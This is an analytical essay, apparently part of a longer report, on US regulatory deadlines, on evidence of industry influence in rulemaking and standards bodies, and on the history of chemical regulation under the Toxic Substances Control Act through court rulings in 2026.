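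Some other courts do not weigh competing considerations once an agency has missed a firm statutory deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the federal appeals court based in Denver considered the Interior Department's failure to designate protected habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow. The department said it lacked the money, but the court ruled that judges must order an agency to act when it misses an absolute deadline set by Congress. In 2002, the appeals court for the western states took the same view of a firm deadline under the Endangered Species Act. A statutory deadline can therefore help a plaintiff much more in Denver than in Washington, where it is only one consideration among several.

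An agency can also bind itself by writing a deadline into its own regulations. Mastrodimos (2023) points out in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* that such a deadline has legal force and that outside parties can enforce it in court. A legislature that can't predict how long a rule will take could therefore require the agency to set its own binding schedule, though the agency might give itself more time than it needs.

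When a plaintiff wins a suit over a missed deadline, essentially all the court can do is order the agency to act within a set time, because, as Gersen and O'Connell explain, courts are rarely in a position to dictate a rule's content. Courts can be quite forceful about timing. Mastrodimos cites a 2018 decision in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring the Department of Energy to remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina within two years. That task has a clear end, but an agency ordered to write a safety rule can comply by writing a weak one.

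Enforcement also depends on outside parties who can show in court that the delay harmed them, because Congress can't in practice sue an agency over a missed deadline. Regulated firms can sometimes show this. Wu (2025) quotes a 1980 appeals court decision, *MCI v. FCC*, which recognised that delay can deprive firms and their competitors of economic opportunities as well as harm the public. A firm waiting for permission therefore has a strong case and a strong incentive to bring it. When delay suits the industry, unions and advocacy groups have to sue instead.

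Sometimes a missed deadline leaves no obvious plaintiff. Sylvester (2024) uses the example of REAL ID, the national standards for identity documents that followed the September 11 attacks. Congress passed the law in 2005 and expected states to comply by 2008, but in December 2022 the Department of Homeland Security was still postponing full enforcement. Stricter documents slightly lower the risk for everybody, so it is hard to see which traveller could prove a personal injury from the delay. Many safety rules have similarly diffuse benefits.

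### Which rules get deadlines, and which get lawsuits

Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of just under 600 deadlines set by courts, against 47% of those set by Congress. He suggests that agencies give court orders higher priority, and R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* adds that the groups that sued often keep watch afterwards. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of going to court, because more than 500 of the court-set deadlines applied to EPA and Interior, the two agencies that were also best at meeting statutory deadlines. EPA met nearly 90% of its court-set deadlines and 64.5% of its statutory ones. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which had most of Interior's court-set deadlines, met 81% of them, against 63% of statutory deadlines for Interior as a whole. These comparisons reduce the gap from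 more than 30 percentage points to about 18 for Interior and 25 for EPA.

Even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to the courts. Plaintiffs choose which missed deadlines to sue over, and they have good reason to choose clear duties that the agency could carry out if it tried. Almost all of Interior's court-set deadlines concerned petitions to protect particular species, a narrower task than designing a new system of regulation. The parties may also negotiate the dates, as in the chromium case, so a court-set deadline can be more realistic than one that Congress set years earlier without knowing how much work was involved. Not every agency responds well to court-set deadlines, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration met only 46% of its 26.

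As Porat notes, court orders can pull staff away from other work, just as statutory deadlines can. An agency that meets its court-set deadlines may therefore not finish more rules overall. Suppose an agency has ten overdue rules and enough staff to finish five this year. If a court orders it to finish a sixth, it postpones one of the original five. The agency then meets every court-set deadline but still finishes only five rules, one of which a litigant chose. This matters less if the agency was idle or stalling, since an order can then produce a rule that would not otherwise exist.

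Studies of statutory deadlines also face a selection problem. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules. If those rules are also harder and more contested, they would take longer anyway, and a simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines will make deadlines look less effective than they are. Another bias works in the opposite direction. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed between 1995 and 2014, found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies may move faster at such times because Congress and the president agree on what they want, and a simple comparison will then attribute that speed to the deadline.

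Statistical controls can deal with some of this, but Yackee and Yackee had to measure a statute's importance by rough signs such as how often scholars cited it. Citation counts don't measure how hard the technical question was or how strongly the industry opposed an answer. A legislature most needs to know these two things before it relies on a deadline, and both probably affect whether it sets one.

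## Studies of who influences the rules once they are deferred

Regulated firms usually have far more contact with American rule-writers than anyone else does, and when agencies change a draft rule, they mostly change it the way the firms want. Researchers have shown this fairly convincingly for some kinds of rule, but have had much less success showing whether the agencies were learning from the firms or giving in to them.

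The test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* helps to show how far the evidence goes. It asks about the public interest, the shift away from it, and the industry's intent and action. Carpenter and Moss compare weaker accusations to a murder case in which neighbours saw the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police would want to question the son, but the argument alone shouldn't convict him. Many scholars use looser standards. In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2014), Yackee complains that there is no clear definition of agency capture or common way to identify it.

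### Before the draft is published

By the time an agency publishes a draft and invites comments, it may already have made most of the important choices. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines this early period for 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air emissions, each covering a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. EPA worked on each draft for almost four years on average. No law required it to log its contacts with outsiders during that time, but it logged many anyway, and law students counted them.

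EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts per rule before the draft came out, and about 170 of them were with industry. Roughly half of the industry contacts followed formal requests for information from EPA, and the rest were informal letters, calls and meetings. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

EPA wanted much of this contact. It initiated more than a third of the informal letters as well as the formal requests. One EPA official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that the agency works closely with firms to avoid writing ridiculous rules, "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Firms also came forward without being asked. A corporate official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to EPA before the agency had really started. The official thought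 the draft had a tremendous impact, though lobbyists may overestimate their own influence.

These records show that industry contacted EPA, and the 300-page draft shows that it meant to influence policy in at least one case. Neither shows that policy shifted, because nobody outside EPA knows what it would have proposed without the contacts. Counting contacts also treats them all as equal, when one call from a former EPA engineer might matter more than a dozen letters from a stranger. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in a paper on lobbyists who move between government and private work, argue that research has yet to account for insider expertise in agency policymaking.

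EPA issued 66 of the 90 air-toxics rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues expect that public interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those deadlines. Such suits are cheap and nearly always succeed, because the court only has to decide whether the statute set a date and whether the agency missed it. Taking part in the technical work costs much more, and the groups mostly stayed out of it. Wagner and colleagues suggest that this combination could backfire, because an agency in a hurry has less time to investigate an industry itself and may depend even more on what the firms tell it. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a deadline can produce an earlier rule that is also more favourable to industry.

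Outsiders can also petition an agency to begin writing a rule. Walters (2019) found that these petitions rarely lead to major change, although the states' 2007 victory over EPA on greenhouse gases had raised hopes that they would advance environmental regulation.

### Comments on the draft

Comments are easier to study than early contacts because researchers can compare the draft with the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. These were mostly obscure rules, with about 42 comments each. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%. Yackee and Yackee found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and that their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

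This study is good evidence that rules shifted towards what businesses asked for, and the comments show that businesses meant to change the rules and acted to do so. It isn't evidence of capture, because it had no independent measure of the public interest. A rule can move towards what businesses want and still improve, for example when a firm points out that a required test doesn't work. The results also may not apply to a prominent safety rule that attracts thousands of comments and heavy press coverage.

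The air-toxics comments were even more one-sided. Industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81% of the total. Public interest groups filed an average of 2.4 and took no part in more than half of the rules. EPA discussed about 22 significant issues in its explanation of each final rule and made changes on 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

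The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. EPA usually didn't name the commenters, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. Their coders also often disagreed. Agreement on the changes that strengthened a rule scored 0.36, while Wagner and colleagues treat 0.75 as a reasonable benchmark. The researchers also couldn't separate large changes from small ones, although fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned only paperwork or compliance dates. Like public interest groups, the state regulators that took a clear position in their comments mostly wanted more protection, although they often disagreed with each other.

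Legal procedure may explain part of the tilt. If an agency adds something substantial to a rule after the comment period, it may have to publish a new draft and take comments again, because people had no chance to respond to the addition. Deleting a requirement is less likely to require this. An agency therefore has a reason to prefer deletions no matter who asks for them, and deletions usually weaken a rule.

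EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted. Suppose it wants an emissions limit of 10 units, proposes 8, and then retreats to 10 after the firms complain. A researcher would record a weakened rule, although the agency got the limit it wanted. Wagner and colleagues doubt that EPA did this. They argue that a deliberately overstrict draft is hard to defend, because courts judge each objection separately and don't ask whether the whole rule is a fair compromise, and that EPA couldn't have predicted how many objections it would face. These arguments are sensible, but settling the question would require EPA's earliest drafts.

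The best evidence that some of the rules were too weak comes from the courts. Environmental groups had successfully challenged five of the six air-toxics rules that had gone to judgment. EPA had, for example, repeatedly declined to limit a pollutant when most firms in the industry had not already found ways to control it. These cases come closest to showing that a rule favoured industry over the public interest, because the statute provides a standard for the public interest and the courts could have found that EPA met it. However, the evidence does not link a particular request from industry to the unlawful part of a rule.

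We also can't infer from five defeats how common the problem was. Environmental groups presumably sued over the rules that looked worst, and Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, reports that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules. But the rules nobody sued over weren't necessarily sound. A group that files no detailed comments generally loses its right to sue over a rule's content, and for most of these rules, no public interest group had commented.

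Public interest groups seem to comment more on rules that receive publicity. Major newspapers covered 12 of the 90 rules, and public interest groups filed an average of almost ten comments on each of those, compared with 1.4 on each of the others. The press coverage probably didn't cause the difference, since most of it appeared after the comment period had closed.

### White House review

Firms and other groups get another chance to influence a rule when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews it. Anyone can ask to meet the reviewers, and since 1993 OMB has had to log the meetings. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied OMB on only 126 of them. For the 119 with usable data, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism software to compare the agency's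 text with the published text. The median rule changed by 11% and the most heavily revised by 86%.

Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, at 5 points, but not statistically significant. Haeder and Yackee conclude that change is more likely when only industry lobbies, but not when only public interest groups do. That contrast is too sharp, because their standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 4 points for an industry meeting and −1.4 to 11.4 for a public interest one. A meeting with public interest groups could therefore have had no effect, or a much bigger effect than a meeting with industry.

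The software also measured how much text changed, not whether the rule became weaker. The two cases that Haeder and Yackee describe are more informative on that point. One was an FDA rule on inhalers that use ozone-depleting substances. Pharmaceutical groups lobbied OMB, one of them asking for a later date for a widely used asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug an extra year. In the other case, a union of administrative law judges lobbied against limits on its members' discretion, and a mandatory scheduling programme became a three-year pilot. In both cases the groups that lobbied got something they wanted, but judging whether the public lost would require separate evidence about patients, the ozone layer and the people waiting for hearings.

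Haeder and Yackee caution that lobbyists may choose to lobby on rules that OMB was likely to change anyway. Their analysis accounts for a rule's length, importance and earlier reviews, but it can't fully exclude this possibility. They take no position on whether the influence is good or bad.

### Standards committees

Standards bodies leave less of a public record than agencies do, so researchers have relied more on asking the people involved. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli summarise more than 200 interviews and surveys of more than 2,000 firms. They studied the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts, and the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which together produce 85% of international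 product standards.

They found that governments play little part and that a country's economic power doesn't determine who wins. The winners hear about planned standards early and arrive with a single agreed position, which depends on how well their domestic standards organisations pass on information and settle disagreements. European organisations do this well for products and American ones for finance, so European interests tend to prevail in product standards and American interests in accounting. Oxford University's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies* adds that China and India are often underrepresented.

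These results concern contests between countries more than contests between industry and the public. A European firm's victory over an American one may leave consumers safer, less safe or unaffected. Büthe and Mattli show that participants act deliberately to get their way and that some systematically succeed, but they don't compare the resulting standards with any account of the public interest, so their work can't establish capture. It does suggest that early notice and a unified position help participants in committees, and firms with permanent standards staff are well placed to have both.

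Industry probably has a larger advantage in a committee than in an agency's comment process. Anyone can read a proposed American rule for free, and commenting on it takes little more than the time to write the comment. Committee work goes on for years. If an expert spends 20 days a year on a standard for three years, the employer gives up 60 days of that person's time and often pays for travel and membership as well. A large manufacturer can treat this as an ordinary business expense, but a small consumer group may have to drop other work. Standards bodies also commonly sell their finished texts and circulate drafts mainly among participants, so outsiders may have to pay to find out what a standard requires.

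Consensus gives reluctant members extra power because a committee usually has to resolve sustained objections from important members, though it seldom needs unanimity. Suppose five members want standards with strictness levels of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and current practice is at 2. A majority vote would tend to settle on 5. If everyone must accept the text, the member who wants 3 can block anything above 4, since it would rather keep current practice. The outcome also depends on the interim default. If having no standard is as bad for that member as a standard of 6, perhaps because it delays sales, the member will accept 5.

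An American agency that ignores a serious objection also risks losing in court. Committees often have their own procedures for handling comments, but outsiders usually have no comparable legal right to a reasoned answer. A committee can therefore set aside a good objection more easily, with less chance that anyone will find out later.

### Information or pressure?

Industry comments may succeed because they contain the technical knowledge that legislators hoped the agency would gather when they deferred the question, such as what the firms' equipment can do and how much a change would cost. In the *Conclusion* to the same book on capture, Moss and Carpenter discuss work by Nolan McCarty, who shows that in complex fields a regulator may appear to favour industry even while pursuing the public interest, because it needs specialised information from the firms. The public may still be better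 off than if the regulator banned the activity or left it alone, but a regulator with more engineers of its own might do better still.

A policy that suits an industry may also suit everyone else. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, a decision that listeners and radio manufacturers supported along with broadcasters. Scholars long attributed the refusal to existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but according to Moss and Carpenter, a closer review of the record found no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters.

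Information and pressure are hard to separate partly because they often arrive in the same comment. When a trade association gives the EPA data showing that a limit is unachievable, it informs the agency and also lays the groundwork for a lawsuit. Industry lawyers say that agencies listen most to technical arguments, and one reason is that agencies want their rules to survive in court. The information can also change how officials see the problem. Moss and Carpenter use "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. Because nobody needs to threaten or bribe such regulators, it is much harder to prove that the industry intended them to depart from the public interest.

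Some findings may reflect pressure rather than information. Haeder and Yackee found more change in a rule when the groups lobbying OMB included top campaign donors. Donations contain no technical information, but big donors can also afford better experts. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* reports that coalitions do better in rulemaking when they mobilise more members of Congress, and that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Most legislators are not technical experts, so their support looks more like pressure than information, although they may prefer to back coalitions that were going to win anyway. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. These coalitions may bring more kinds of knowledge, or they may be riskier to offend.

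With better data, researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing rules for which the agency had its own evidence with rules for which it depended on the firms. In some of the air-toxics cases, states gave EPA permits they had already issued, which showed what equipment in use could achieve. Suppose EPA granted 60% of industry's requests when it had no such permits. If it granted only 30% when it had them, firms probably succeeded because they had information that EPA otherwise lacked. If it still granted 60%, information would be a much weaker explanation.

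Researchers could also check the firms' claims afterwards. If EPA relaxed a limit because firms called it unachievable, but similar plants in a stricter state were meeting it, EPA acted on bad information. One such error wouldn't prove that firms had pressured EPA, but a long run of them in the same direction would be hard to explain as EPA learning from what firms told it. Researchers could also compare how an agency responds to comments that contain equally good data but come from different senders, such as a trade association and a university, since an agency that wants information should treat them alike.

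American agencies publish enough drafts, comments and replies for researchers to attempt most of this work. It would be much harder to study a standards committee that shares its drafts and objections only with its members.

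## Chemicals: fifty years of the US Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 allowed EPA to restrict or ban a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, but Congress didn't define the phrase. EPA had to consider the chemical's harms and the economic consequences of restricting it, and decide for itself how much risk was too much. According to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), most American laws on chemicals give no guideline for an acceptable level of risk.

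Congress was more specific about what EPA had to prove. Courts normally strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily. Under TSCA, they had to strike down a rule unless "substantial evidence" in the record supported it, which is generally a harder test for an agency to pass. EPA also had to choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with the risk. Before it could require companies to provide data on a chemical, EPA had to show that the chemical posed certain risks, according to GAO's 2013 testimony *Chemical Regulation*, and showing this could itself require data.

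TSCA let chemicals already in use stay on the market until EPA acted on each one, and tens of thousands stayed without any safety testing. A firm could therefore benefit from having no information to give EPA, whereas in the air-toxics rules firms gained influence by supplying it.

In the 1976 Act, Congress itself banned the manufacture of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment, from a date set in the statute, subject to exemptions. It left decisions about almost every other existing chemical to EPA.

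### The asbestos test case

EPA chose asbestos as the first real test of its new power. Scientists had broadly agreed since the 1960s that asbestos caused cancer, so a ban on it was presumably the easiest to justify.

EPA still took ten years to issue a rule on asbestos, as Judge Jerry Smith (1991) recounts in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. It announced in 1979 that it was considering one, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1986 EPA concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk and proposed at least four options, ranging from warning labels to a ban phased in over ten years. In 1989 it issued a final rule banning most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million, which is between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life.

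Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously struck down the ban. The judges objected mainly that EPA had compared the ban only with doing nothing. Suppose warning labels would save 50 lives for $50 million, handling controls 150 lives for $300 million, and a ban 200 lives for $800 million. Compared with doing nothing, the ban costs $4 million per life saved. Compared with the controls, it saves 50 more lives for another $500 million, or $10 million each. The court said EPA had to work through the milder options and show that none of them would reduce the risk to an adequate level, a term Congress had not defined either. If the controls would reduce it that far, EPA couldn't impose the ban, even if it thought the 50 extra lives were worth $10 million each.

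The court also objected that EPA had relied heavily on benefits it hadn't quantified. The judges said such benefits could tip a close case but didn't entitle the agency to impose unlimited costs. EPA had also made a procedural mistake by waiting until the hearings were over to tell the public that it would use "analogous exposure" estimates, which were the basis for most of its analysis of some products.

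EPA staff and environmental groups concluded that the statute's cost-benefit requirement had made the ban impossible to defend. Rothschild, drawing on EPA's archives, disputes this and mainly blames two other problems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget fought EPA over whether OSHA, the workplace safety agency, should regulate asbestos instead, and EPA refused to count all the harms and put a money value on them. Rothschild argues that EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. If so, the 1976 standard was demanding but not impossible to meet, and EPA and the White House share the blame with Congress.

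### A power that EPA stopped using

The court sent the asbestos rule back to EPA, which could have filled the gaps and tried again. EPA never reissued the rule, and it didn't try to ban another existing chemical under the same power before Congress amended the law in 2016. This comes close to abandonment, because nobody seriously doubted that asbestos was dangerous and the remaining work was mostly to compare a ban with milder measures.

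By 2013 EPA had issued rules to ban or limit only five existing chemicals or classes of chemical, out of tens of thousands listed for commercial use. Even that count overstates what deferring decisions to EPA achieved, because it includes asbestos, where the ban failed in court, and PCBs, where Congress had made the main decision itself.

The harm from such a pause appears slowly, because asbestos diseases take decades to develop. Rothschild cites research estimating that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, but most of those people were probably exposed before 1989, so a ban that year would not have saved them. People exposed during the pause may still fall ill decades from now.

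From 2009 EPA tried to do more with the powers it had. It required companies to test 34 chemicals and planned to add 23 more. But a testing rule took three to five years to finalise, and companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the tests. In 2012 EPA listed 83 chemicals for risk assessment, and GAO calculated that EPA would need at least ten years to assess them all at the pace it was then working at.

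### What Congress settled in 2016 and what it deferred again

Industry helped end the stalemate. While EPA did little, the states passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, including bans on particular flame retardants. Manufacturers can't easily make a different product for each state, so they pressed Republicans in Congress for uniform federal rules. Democrats agreed to let federal law override more state law, and in return got a stronger TSCA. Congress passed the compromise in 2016 as the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act.

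Congress settled several points in the new text. EPA may no longer consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and the "least burdensome" requirement is gone. Once EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical to the extent necessary to remove that risk. Whenever it finishes an evaluation, it must choose another high-priority chemical to evaluate.

Congress also added a series of deadlines. EPA must publish the scope of an evaluation within six months of starting it and finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension. It must then propose a rule within one year of the evaluation and issue the final rule within two, although it can extend these dates under certain conditions. Choosing the chemical takes another nine to twelve months beforehand, according to Mondaq's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride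 Case*. Even if EPA meets every deadline and doesn't extend the rulemaking dates, it needs about six years to get from choosing a chemical to a final rule. The law has no hammer clause, so an existing chemical stays on sale if EPA misses a date.

The schedule is also slow relative to the number of chemicals. EPA's list includes about 42,000 in active use, and at a rate of 20 every three years, EPA would need about 6,300 years to evaluate them all. Most will not need a full evaluation, but the choice of which chemicals to examine is one of the most important decisions Congress left to EPA.

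Congress still didn't define an unreasonable risk. In June 2025 David Fischer, a former deputy head of EPA's chemicals office in the first Trump administration, hoped a court would address how EPA should define it, according to Inside TSCA's *Former EPA Chemicals Deputy Hopes Court Addresses TSCA Risk Standard* (2025). Congress also left room for argument over whether EPA should judge a chemical as a whole or one use at a time, and whether it should assume that workers wear protective equipment. These choices can decide whether EPA finds an unreasonable risk at all.

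### Late again, with a different default

EPA published the scope of its first ten evaluations on time in June 2017, then missed all but one of the later deadlines, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). GAO counted only the evaluation of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers, as on time, though EPA filed it four days late. The other nine evaluations were two to seven months late, a reasonable result for a new programme. The rules took much longer. By February 2023 EPA had proposed only one, for asbestos, four months after the deadline. It issued its final rule on methylene chloride in May 2024, almost two years late.

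Congress had also changed what happens to a new chemical until EPA decides on it. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA, unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and took action. EPA made a formal decision on only about 20% of these notices, so companies could start making most new chemicals without one. Since 2016, EPA has had to make a decision on every notice, and the company can't start until it does.

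This reversal protected the public much better during the wait, but it didn't produce quick decisions. EPA had to make about five times as many formal decisions for the same number of notices, on a roughly level budget. Typically, fewer than 10% of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022 took 90 days or less. The pace hasn't recovered. EPA completed 135 reviews in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before, and its backlog grew by 19, according to Prero, Culleen and colleagues in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*. The average review took several years, although the few decisions EPA made on notices it had received that year took less than six months.

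The new reviews seem to have substance, since 84% of the decisions in 2025 came with some form of regulation. But delay can also do harm. An existing chemical stays on sale while EPA studies it, whereas a new one stays off the market. If the new chemical is a safer replacement, a slow review keeps people exposed to the old one for longer. Congress created a similar imbalance between old and new medical devices in 1976.

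### Methylene chloride and the return of the burden of proof

EPA finished rules for five of the first ten chemicals in 2024, and all five rules were challenged in court. The methylene chloride case was the first to test a rule that the 2016 amendments required, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

EPA had examined 53 uses of the solvent. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, it found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). At the time, EPA generally assumed that workers always had protective equipment and used it properly. In 2021, under President Biden, it dropped that assumption and decided to make a single risk finding for each "whole chemical". The 2024 rule banned 40 of the uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls,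 including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's limit of 25.

Industry groups sued because they thought the rule went too far. Business groups argued in a brief that EPA was trying to eliminate all risk when the law covered only unreasonable risk, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA* (2024). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it wanted a stricter rule. *Court tosses union's bid to defend rule on deadly solvent* (Borst, 2024) reports that the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, asked to help defend the rule and that the court refused twice, the second time without explanation.

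In March 2025, EPA's new leadership was still defending the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA Again Defends Ban of Most Methylene Chloride Uses* (2025). Two months later, EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions, according to the same outlet's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule and the risk finding behind it, so neither has legal force. It held that "errors of law occurred and substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision", and denied the Sierra Club's petition. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) sets out the main reasons. The court read TSCA as requiring a separate risk finding for each use, so EPA couldn't rely on one finding for the whole chemical. The court also held that EPA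 lacked adequate evidence for assuming that workers go without protective equipment, and that EPA had to explain why it needed limits so far below OSHA's, because the statute allows regulation only "to the extent necessary".

EPA's estimate of workers' exposure to a chemical can depend heavily on whether it assumes they wear protective equipment. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 50 parts per million of a solvent, and a respirator cuts the wearer's exposure tenfold. If EPA assumes that everybody wears one, exposure is 5 parts per million. If it assumes that nobody does, exposure is 50. If 80% of workers wear one, the average is 14, but a fifth of the workers still breathe 50. EPA had good reasons to stop assuming that everybody wears the equipment, since OSHA's standards don't cover the self-employed and some employers ignore them. But it went to the opposite extreme and assumed that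 nobody does, when evidence of how many workers actually wear it would have been more useful.

The ruling also supports one of Rothschild's main arguments. The Democrats' top priority in 2016 was removing cost-benefit analysis from risk findings, and Rothschild warned that this wouldn't fix the underlying shortage of good evidence. The court's reasons in 2026 were largely about evidence of risk. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the judges sharply criticized EPA's method of assessing risk and held that EPA can't dismiss information in the record without a robust justification.

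Under the same standard of evidence, a court can also fault a rule for being too weak. Congress required EPA to reduce exposure, as far as practicable, to certain chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. One is the flame retardant decaBDE. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026) that EPA lacked substantial evidence for deciding not to regulate decaBDE further in recycling, disposal, wastewater and sewage sludge. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court sent the matter back to EPA but left the existing rule in force. People therefore kept some protection from decaBDE while EPA reconsidered, whereas the methylene chloride ruling removed all the protections in the 2024 rule.

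### The second asbestos ban

Asbestos was also among the first ten chemicals. EPA first evaluated only chrysotile, the one type that companies still imported or used in new products. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses, with phase-out periods of months to years. These uses included brake parts, industrial gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The ban came 45 years after EPA's first notice on asbestos and 33 years after the first ban failed. In 2025 EPA began to reconsider the new ban, but it stopped that July.

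Chemical industry associations argued in court that the ban went too far. The United Steelworkers union wanted interim protection for more of the workers who handle asbestos gaskets, and a group of health organisations, doctors and firefighters' unions wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos. Their cases went to the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the 1989 ban.

On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles a party to sue. The judges, rather than EPA, had raised the issue a few days before the hearing (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The industry associations had written almost nothing about standing, and the record didn't show which companies belonged to them when they sued. Olin Corporation, which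 the rule directly regulated, had dropped out in May.

The other challengers also failed. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the Steelworkers described thousands of exposed workers but named none of them. The firefighters cited federal data showing that they get mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, at twice the rate of the general population, but the court called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture.

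The ban therefore remains in force, but no court has decided whether EPA had enough evidence for it. The judges expressly declined to discuss what the methylene chloride ruling would mean for future challenges. The ban may well have survived only because the associations' lawyers left out some affidavits, so the dismissal does not prove that the 2016 amendments fixed the problem of 1991.

The ban also leaves out asbestos that is already in place, such as old insulation. In 2019 an appeals court ruled that EPA had wrongly excluded such "legacy" uses from its evaluations. EPA finished a second evaluation covering them in late 2024 but proposed no further restrictions in 2025.

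### Capture, or something duller?

The chemical industry has tried to shape TSCA by suing over both asbestos bans, lobbying for the 2016 law and challenging the 2024 rules. But winning in open court is weak evidence of regulatory capture, since the judges were applying a standard of proof that Congress wrote.

The slow reviews of new chemicals are evidence against industry capture as the main cause of delay. Firms want quick decisions on new products, so an agency that served them would be slow on old chemicals and fast on new ones. EPA has been slow on both, which suggests it has too few people. EPA officials told GAO the same. They have an interest in asking for more money, but other facts support them. Funding stayed roughly level for six years after 2016 while the workload grew. Congress had allowed EPA to recover up to 25% of the programme's costs through fees, but EPA collected only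 about 13% of a cost estimate that was itself too low. GAO also blamed EPA for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep the staff it needed.

Changes of administration have also caused long delays. EPA needs about six years to take a chemical from selection to a final rule, and a presidential term lasts four, so work on nearly every rule spans an election. EPA wrote its basic procedure for risk evaluations in 2017, replaced it in 2024 and proposed a third version in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes how the third version would abandon the "whole chemical" approach. EPA officials told GAO that reopening the first ten evaluations in 2021 had contributed to delays in the rules that depended on them, but that leaving the evaluations unchanged could have exposed EPA to lawsuits and further delay.

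Three more of the 2024 rules are now in doubt. EPA plans to finish a revised rule on perchloroethylene, a solvent, in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026). It is also reconsidering its rule on carbon tetrachloride. Unions dropped their suit over a third solvent, trichloroethylene, to argue about EPA's planned revision instead, Bloomberg Law reported in *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA’s Revision* (2026).

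Suspicion of capture is most reasonable for the changes EPA proposed in 2025, some of which match what industry had asked for. But the Fifth Circuit has since agreed with industry that the statute requires a finding for each use. If we infer the public interest from the statute, as Carpenter suggests, EPA has made mistakes in both directions. Its 2017 procedure was too narrow because it left out legacy uses, and its 2024 rule on methylene chloride went further than its evidence allowed. The case for capture would be stronger if the revised solvent rules were weaker in the ways firms had requested, with no new evidence to justify the change.

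The burden of proof seems to best explain the long pause after 1991, though EPA's failure to try again made it worse. Since 2016, staff shortages and political reversals explain more of the delay, and the burden of proof mostly determines which rules survive.

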